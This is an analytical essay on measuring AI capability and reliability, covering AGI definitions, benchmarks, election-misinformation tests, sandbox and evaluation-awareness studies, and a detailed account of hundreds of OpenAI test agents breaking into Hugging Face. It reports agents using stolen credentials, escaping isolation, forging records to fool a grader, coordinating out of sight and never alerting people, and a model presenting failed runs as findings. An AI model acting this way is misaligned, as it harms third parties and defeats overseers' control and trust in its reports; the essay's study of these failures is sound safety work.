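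Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, makes a similar but informal judgement in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he acknowledges, most actual jobs. He calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

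Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI in *A Definition of AGI* as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use a theory of human intelligence that psychologists draw on to design IQ tests, and divide cognition into ten domains worth ten points each. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are well behind Astra and Fable 5.2.

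GPT-5's domain scores are more informative than its total. It earned all ten points in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and search tools as workarounds that hide this gap. They also chose to weight the domains equally and take an ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 57%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores together, would give it zero because one domain is zero.

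### Strong results on tasks with checkable answers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored about 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which leaves little room to measure further improvement on that tier. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic fields, the AGI Society lists a score of 57.2%, even with tools.

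Percentages like these are hard to compare because each benchmark has its own difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to put results on a common scale by using human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

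*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore has an even chance on a task that would occupy a skilled person for 27 hours. The model itself may finish much sooner, or run for longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, which are mostly in software and have checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

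A 50% success rate is well below what most people would call reliable. Suppose a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long, about 5.4 hours. The curve's slope, *b*, is then about 0.86, and the curve predicts 99% success on tasks of about eight minutes. The curve can't be trusted that far from its midpoint, but it shows how a model can be impressive at day-long projects and still need checking on short ones.

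Statisticians have found weaknesses in the scale as well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, but a straight line on METR's chart can hide this difference because both are tenfold increases.

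The human times are uncertain too. The pseudonymous analysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR originally averaged the successful human attempts and treated the result as exact. Counting failed attempts as well raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for fast growth is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours. However, METR may have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which could affect the trend, and this possible bias remains untested.

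It's also unclear how well these time horizons apply to work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not make the extrapolations, and the ratios partly reflect errors in them. Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Still, a gap that large is a reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over to AI.

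### Weaker results on whole jobs and matters of judgement

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its finished work with what a paid professional delivered. The main score is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good. The index excludes work that involves talking with the client or working in a team.

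The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large rise for thirteen months, but the best score is still below half, on a set of projects that suits AI better than freelance work as a whole. Of the benchmarks here, this index comes nearest to testing the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers to *most* economically valuable work. Astra, the model Brockman was talking about, falls well short of that standard.

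Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October version, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect of an employee's work, and the score is the share of items the model's output meets. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

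Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as nearly two-thirds of the way to automation, because the missing items may be the hard ones. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who read only the polished write-up would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

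Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index combining many benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

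No model passed any task, but Epoch had earlier removed a task that a model could do. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. A benchmark that drops each task once models master it will always show models failing. Epoch is also a single workplace, and its staff set the standard and judged the results. The test is good evidence that current models can't replace these researchers, but it doesn't measure what share of all office work the models could take over.

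METR's November update also included judgement tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Marcus (2026) had predicted this pattern on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to perform best where a computer can check the answer.

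This unevenness arises because developers can reward a correct program or proof immediately in reinforcement learning, but a new research direction may take years to show results, which leaves little to reward.

The unevenness gives limited reassurance about safety, because models are strong in one of the areas that containment and security testing are meant to cover. Breaking into a computer is also a task with a checkable result, since the intruder either gets in or doesn't, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Models' poor taste in research questions does little to offset this strength. They are weaker at the open-ended judgement people want when they ask for advice.

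### Training, context and stored memory

People use "learning" to describe different processes in language models. Suppose a company wants an assistant to follow a new rule about travel expenses. It could retrain the model on examples that apply the rule. This changes the weights, so the new behaviour appears in every later conversation, and nobody can find the rule by reading the weights. An employee could instead paste the rule into a conversation, which puts it in the model's context, the material the model processes to produce a reply. The model can then apply the rule without any change to its weights, but only until that conversation ends.

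Stored memory works around that loss. Software outside the model saves a note about expenses and inserts it into the context of later conversations. The weights still do not change, and the model processes the note much like any other text. How well this works depends on what the software saves and whether it retrieves the right note when the subject comes up again.

The major chatbots mostly combine fixed weights with context and stored memory. Developers periodically release newly trained versions, but conversations do not normally change a model's weights. The chatbots lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge or skills through changes to the weights without losing old ones. This is difficult because training on new material tends to overwrite what the model already knew.

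In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model forgets when it is trained on new facts. After ordinary retraining, its score on a set of older questions fell by 89%. When they updated only a small set of memory components that the new facts activated most distinctively, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned just as much. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) put a demonstration of a skill into a model's context, which improved its answers, and then trained the same model to give similar answers without the demonstration. In effect, this moves what the model learned in context into its weights. The model learned several skills in succession with much less forgetting than under standard training.

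Temporary adaptation has also proved useful in competitions. In the 2026 ARC Prize, a contest of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, the winning score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the progress across the contest partly to test-time adaptation, which can include adjusting a model's weights while it works on a puzzle. The winning systems are open source and run offline, so these techniques are not confined to large companies.

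How a system learns affects which precautions work. A person can read a stored note, delete it and check whether the unwanted behaviour stops. Changes to weights are harder to inspect, so the developer would have to retest the system or restore an earlier copy. In today's products, most of the change after release happens through context and memory, and one benchmark's results show how much that can matter.

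### How retained state changed Astra's score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based environments that resemble puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and plan. Humans can solve all the environments. The foundation behind the benchmark defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a system takes as well as whether it succeeds.

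Evaluators run the test by connecting the model to a harness, software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other, a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that work can continue. The headline scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

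Those two figures come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much work the model does before each move. The comparison changes slightly when both figures come from the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
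| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |

With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference to the score. Without it, a lower setting greatly reduced the score and made the test more expensive because Astra needed more moves. Some of what looks like weak reasoning under the standard harness is therefore probably due to Astra having to work things out again.

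OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the effect of turning on retained reasoning and compaction. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with both settings on. Because OpenAI turned them on together, the headline results don't show how much each contributed. They also don't compare memory with no memory, since the standard harness allows notes.

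Both harnesses are reasonable choices. The standard one allows a fair ranking because it treats every company's models alike. The adapter is closer to what a customer can get from the model by using the developer's own features. A safety evaluator should care most about the adapter, because an attacker or a badly supervised agent will not be limited to the standard harness. The same weights scored 38.6% with one harness and 98.4% with the other, and a gap that large on a test of hacking or biology could reverse a decision about release.

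Retained state also complicates monitoring. ARC Prize could read Astra's notes and found that it had turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking events. But ARC Prize describes the reasoning state that the adapter carries forward as "opaque". The setup in which a model performs best may therefore be the one in which outside evaluators can see least of how it does so, which is a practical reason to give them deeper access than ordinary customers have.

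Near-perfect scores do not settle the argument about AGI either. The AGI Society notes that ARC Prize itself cautions that saturating the benchmark is not proof of AGI. The environments require only basic knowledge of things such as objects and counting, and they have definite goals, even if the player has to discover them. Someone learning to manage a hospital well gets much slower feedback, and people may disagree about the goal.

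### Aims, and work that nobody can score

A capability benchmark measures how often a model succeeds at a set task. It provides little evidence about how the model would use the same ability under other instructions, or when the permitted route to its goal is blocked. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that it is a capable hacker in that setting. OpenAI built a separate test for whether it would break into something without permission. A high capability score can justify limiting a model's access, but no capability score, high or low, can justify removing the limit on the grounds that the model can be trusted not to misuse that access.

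Low scores deserve particular suspicion, because a model that has the ability may still fail if the harness discards its work or the model holds back. Benchmarks themselves are also often flawed. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others.

Benchmarks also sample human work unevenly. Tasks whose answers a computer can check are the easiest both to train models on and to write tests for. Models may therefore look more generally capable than they are, because benchmarks concentrate on the kinds of tasks where training has worked best. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, much as schools teach to an exam.

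Human grading extends the evidence to graphic design and research plans, but it is slow and works only where graders can recognise good work. Nobody can grade advice about a career or a foreign policy when a model gives it, and even years later it may be unclear how the alternative would have turned out. Using another model as the grader is cheaper, but in Epoch's November test the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

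## Controlled tests of how reliably models behave

Tests of reliability, unlike capability benchmarks, measure how often a model does what people intended. The failures fall into three groups. A factual error is a false or outdated statement, such as the wrong deadline for registering to vote. Inconsistency means treating similar requests differently without good reason, such as answering a question in English but refusing it in Spanish. Misconduct in pursuit of a task means violating a restriction to get the work done, as when an agent finds and uses a password that nobody gave it.

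Ordinary product safety measures can handle factual errors, because testers can compare answers with an official record and check whether the next version does better. They can also handle most inconsistency, though testers have to ask each question many times and in many wordings. These measures alone can't handle misconduct, because a model may behave better during testing than in use. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) makes a similar distinction, listing "product functionality issues" and loss of control separately under risks from malfunctions.

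### Factual errors in answers about voting

Voting rules are a good subject for testing accuracy. They have official answers, which differ between states and change between elections, and a wrong answer can keep someone from voting.

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) explains that the researchers took questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered every candidate in 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead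 a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, an error that can stop people from voting.

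Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its developer interface. According to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. If so, inactive safeguards explain little of the gap.

An earlier test gave a much more favourable result. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the election group States United, reports that 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers to common voter questions and 6.9% of those from Google's AI search contained a verifiable error in autumn 2025. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 answers about three states. At least 79 of those were bare lists of links, which contain no claims to get wrong. Even with no errors in the remaining 323, the true error rate for such questions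 could be almost 1%. That is still far below one in ten, so chance alone can't explain the difference between the two tests.

The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

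| Test | Products | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI | A factual claim that official sources contradict | 0% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Seven chatbots and search features | A wrong or outdated fact in an answer about voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

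The tests used different questions, products and months, so the table doesn't show a trend. Answer length may also affect the error rates. If each claim has a 4% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten independent claims contains an error about 34% of the time. An error rate for chatbots therefore means little without the questions and the scoring rule.

Accuracy has probably improved over a longer period. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in an early 2024 test, most testers judged about half of the models' answers inaccurate. One model produced the claim that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows.

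Voters who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, which also returns errors. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One specialist thought a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did that well with a search engine. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the comparison matters because traditional search was never perfectly useful or neutral. A chatbot with a 14% error rate could therefore be an improvement for some voters, but the voting test had no group using ordinary search, so it can't show whether it is.

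### Invented facts and false sources

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post study, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested chatbots for answers that were made up rather than out of date. They asked six popular chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a Senate race that wasn't on the ballot, and Claude's guide for a Wyoming address listed local politicians as candidates for federal office. The chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district 48% of the time.

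That 48% measures missing information, not invented information. The nearest 2026 figure for invention comes from a study that The New York Times commissioned on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. As States United describes it, the summaries cited sources that did not support their claims at rates from 37% to 56%, depending on the model used. The questions were general, not about elections. These figures show how often a reader who checked the source would find nothing to confirm the answer, but they will overstate how often the summaries are false, because a claim can be true even if the cited page does not support it.

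Schaul and Duncan found that the chatbots often relied on websites with wrong information that itself seemed to be AI-generated. A better model that used the same pages could repeat the same mistakes, so a developer has to check what the product retrieves as well as how the model writes.

Ordinary product design offers several remedies. In the States United test, ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its answers about where to vote, but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions. A chatbot usually can't match a voter's address to a precinct, so it has to refer the voter to the official lookup tool. A developer could require the same referral for deadlines. A developer could also stop generating answers, as Google did for many election queries during the study, when it began returning only links. This removed the risk of a false summary, but also any advice about which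 site was official.

### Different answers to similar requests

The voting test included Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The products refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An error rate based only on completed answers would exclude these cases.

Answers can also vary by day and by user. After Google introduced its lists of links in February 2026, written summaries returned on some dates and then disappeared again. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how election answers differ between users, but said it was too early for definitive conclusions about accuracy or bias.

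A tester who asks each question only once can easily miss inconsistency. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline 20% of the time, the tester needs 14 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the error. Repeating these trials across fifty states and several languages is expensive, but manufacturers use the same method when they test many copies of a part.

### Tests of whether agents stay in a sandbox

To test for misconduct, the tester gives an agent a task and a limit, then checks whether the agent kept to the limit when breaking it would have helped. There is no official record to compare with the agent's answer.

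Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Because the sandbox was weak, the results reflect the model's willingness to leave more than its ability to do so. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but without the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that let Anthropic offer Fable to everyone.

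The twelvefold fall from Mythos 5 is unlikely to come from weaker abilities, because *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding software vulnerabilities. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to rank the two newer models.

A rate of 3.1% is still high for an agent that works all day. If the agent met 100 openings like those in the test, and its behavior in each was independent of the others, it would have about a 96% chance of going through at least one. A well-built sandbox should have far fewer openings, however.

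Good results on one test of conduct may not extend to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, even though it seldom left the sandbox. The sandbox test measures whether a model breaks limits on its own initiative, while the other measures whether it will help a person with bad intentions. A customer who saw only the 3.3% sandbox result would not know about the low refusal rate.

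### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often do this.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Mythos 5.2 before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure does not show whether the model acted on that possibility, which Anthropic tried to measure.

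In Anthropic's method, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge scores the readouts from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the same post, cheema argues that Anthropic says too little about whether those choices made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much.

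A simple calculation shows why the missing information matters. Let *s* be the share of test scenarios in which suspicion changes the model's conduct. Let *a* be the rate of misconduct in those scenarios and *b* the rate in all the others. The tester observes only the average:

observed rate = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspected a test in 43% of runs, an observed misbehavior rate of 3.1% would mean that it misbehaved in about 5.4% of the other runs. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, that figure would be about 78%. The 78% is an extreme bound, not an estimate, because both rates of suspicion come from tests other than the sandbox test, and the 96% counts every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test. But the low average alone can't rule it out.

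A model can also misbehave more when it suspects it is being tested. A model given a hacking exercise may attack a target because it takes the target to be part of the exercise. The test could then overstate how often the model would attack a real person. The direction of the bias may depend on whether the model treats the situation as a test of its character or as a game with no real victims.

AISI examined the second possibility after an incident during one of its own cybersecurity tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI's accompanying post, *Investigating alignment failures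 in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

These results suggest that believing it was in a game is a weak excuse for the model's conduct, at least for Mythos 5. If that belief had caused the attacks, contradicting it should have reduced them. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

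Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal a test. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, where the work is not staged for an alignment test. Neither approach is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

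### How far the effects of training carry over

Training can greatly reduce misconduct on a particular test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the model might misbehave. In one approach, they trained a model directly on similar dilemmas. Its score on the test improved, but its results in separate audits of its behaviour did not.

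Another approach, training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though in the test the model itself faced the dilemma. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. At least some of what a model learns about good conduct can therefore carry over to quite different situations.

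If a developer trains a model on scenarios that resemble a published safety test, the model's score can improve while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise the test, because it may have learned only a narrow habit. Outside evaluators therefore need scenarios that the developer has not used in training.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training can transfer, which they showed with particular methods, older models and a limited set of tests. A developer can't assume that a successful intervention will transfer until someone has tested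 the model in situations very different from those used in training.

Factual errors are different because a developer can fix a wrong election deadline without changing the model's character. The developer can connect the product to an official database or send the user to the election office. These fixes won't stop errors on every other subject, but they work where the developer applies them, and testers can confirm this.

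### Whether misconduct in tests predicts misconduct in use

One view is that these tests mostly produce artefacts of their design. The researcher writes a situation in which breaking a rule is useful, weakens the barrier to breaking it, and often tells the model that the setting is a simulation. Few ordinary tasks combine all of these features, so a 39% rate in such scenarios doesn't mean that Mythos 5 would misuse credentials in 39% of its jobs.

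This objection is a strong reason not to use the percentage as a forecast, but a weaker reason to doubt that the behaviour exists, since a model that uses a stray password in a staged office can also find one in a real office. Staged and real settings can also overlap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models that had been told they were in a simulation reached real outside systems through a misconfigured test.

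The ranking of models is some evidence that the tests predict behaviour in other settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did much worse than its successors in the sandbox tests, and that its unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of AISI's cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they tested. But AISI's exercise was also an evaluation, with cyber safeguards switched off and internet access on. The agreement therefore shows that the result extends from one kind of test to another, and is weaker evidence of how the models behave in a customer's ordinary work.

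The voting test is less vulnerable to this problem because it used questions that people actually type into Google, and there is no obvious reason a chatbot would give a different registration deadline when it detects a test. Its error rates are therefore a more direct guide to how often chatbots make errors in ordinary use, at least for similar questions in the same period.

In tests for misconduct, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. If a model breaks a limit, it will sometimes do so under some conditions, whereas a model that keeps to the limit may be well aligned, may have recognised the test, or may have learned to behave well only in scenarios of that type. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, for example, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity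 evaluations.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated, and both may have contributed. To separate them, evaluators would need to compare how the same model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, which is the measurement cheema wants Anthropic to publish. Without that comparison, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is weak grounds for giving the newer model a weaker sandbox, though it is a good reason to prefer that model.

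## Incidents in which models acted outside their instructions

Sandbox tests do not show whether a model would do the same to real people or companies. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did act against real companies and people, in every case during testing or internal work rather than customer use. Reports on three cases are detailed enough to examine which limit failed and whether ordinary computer security would have stopped the agents.

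### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. From 7 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed during the incident.

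The agents could install software from a shared internal package store. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help by putting a message in a folder name there, and other agents began to reply the same way. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

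Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which was all they needed to submit to pass. But the benchmark's published paper led them to expect a grader that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this grader, which OpenAI's version did not have. They tried to swap the program they had to attack for an easier one, forged records of their own commands, and set traps to find out how the scoring worked. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the others.

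The agents targeted Hugging Face because its private datasets might contain records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it uploaded a specially made dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose files, and hundreds of agents joined in. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. The system classified 97 as interested in the scorer. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and obtaining solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

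The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. California later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

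The package store had a route to the internet, and agents used previously unknown flaws in the store to send out their own requests. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many of its internal agents, but not in these evaluations. People missed warnings. In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. After agents overloaded the store on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew of and resumed the evaluations. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

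OpenAI restricted access to the research model behind most of the activity. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, for two weeks according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Shortly before releasing Astra in September, it announced stronger sandbox isolation and wider monitoring of reasoning. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

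OpenAI's account partly supports Heidy Khlaaf's view that basic engineering would have prevented the break-in. A package store with no route to the internet would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, whatever their aims. On 19 July agents got further into OpenAI's systems through a publicly known flaw in the operating system. But the company had tested the sandbox, and the agents defeated it by combining several previously unknown flaws and sharing what they found. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain vital, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

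OpenAI's staff had the tools of ordinary security but did not apply the part of the AGI approach that treats the software itself as a possible adversary. They repaired the store after the July outage and put agents back to work on the same benchmark about three days after the outage began, sooner than anyone would have let a human intruder back in.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning has no close equivalent in ordinary security. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company had already used hindsight to improve how it detects this kind of behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public products can make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. However, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700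 attackers, and in July a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

### Malicious code in a UK government test

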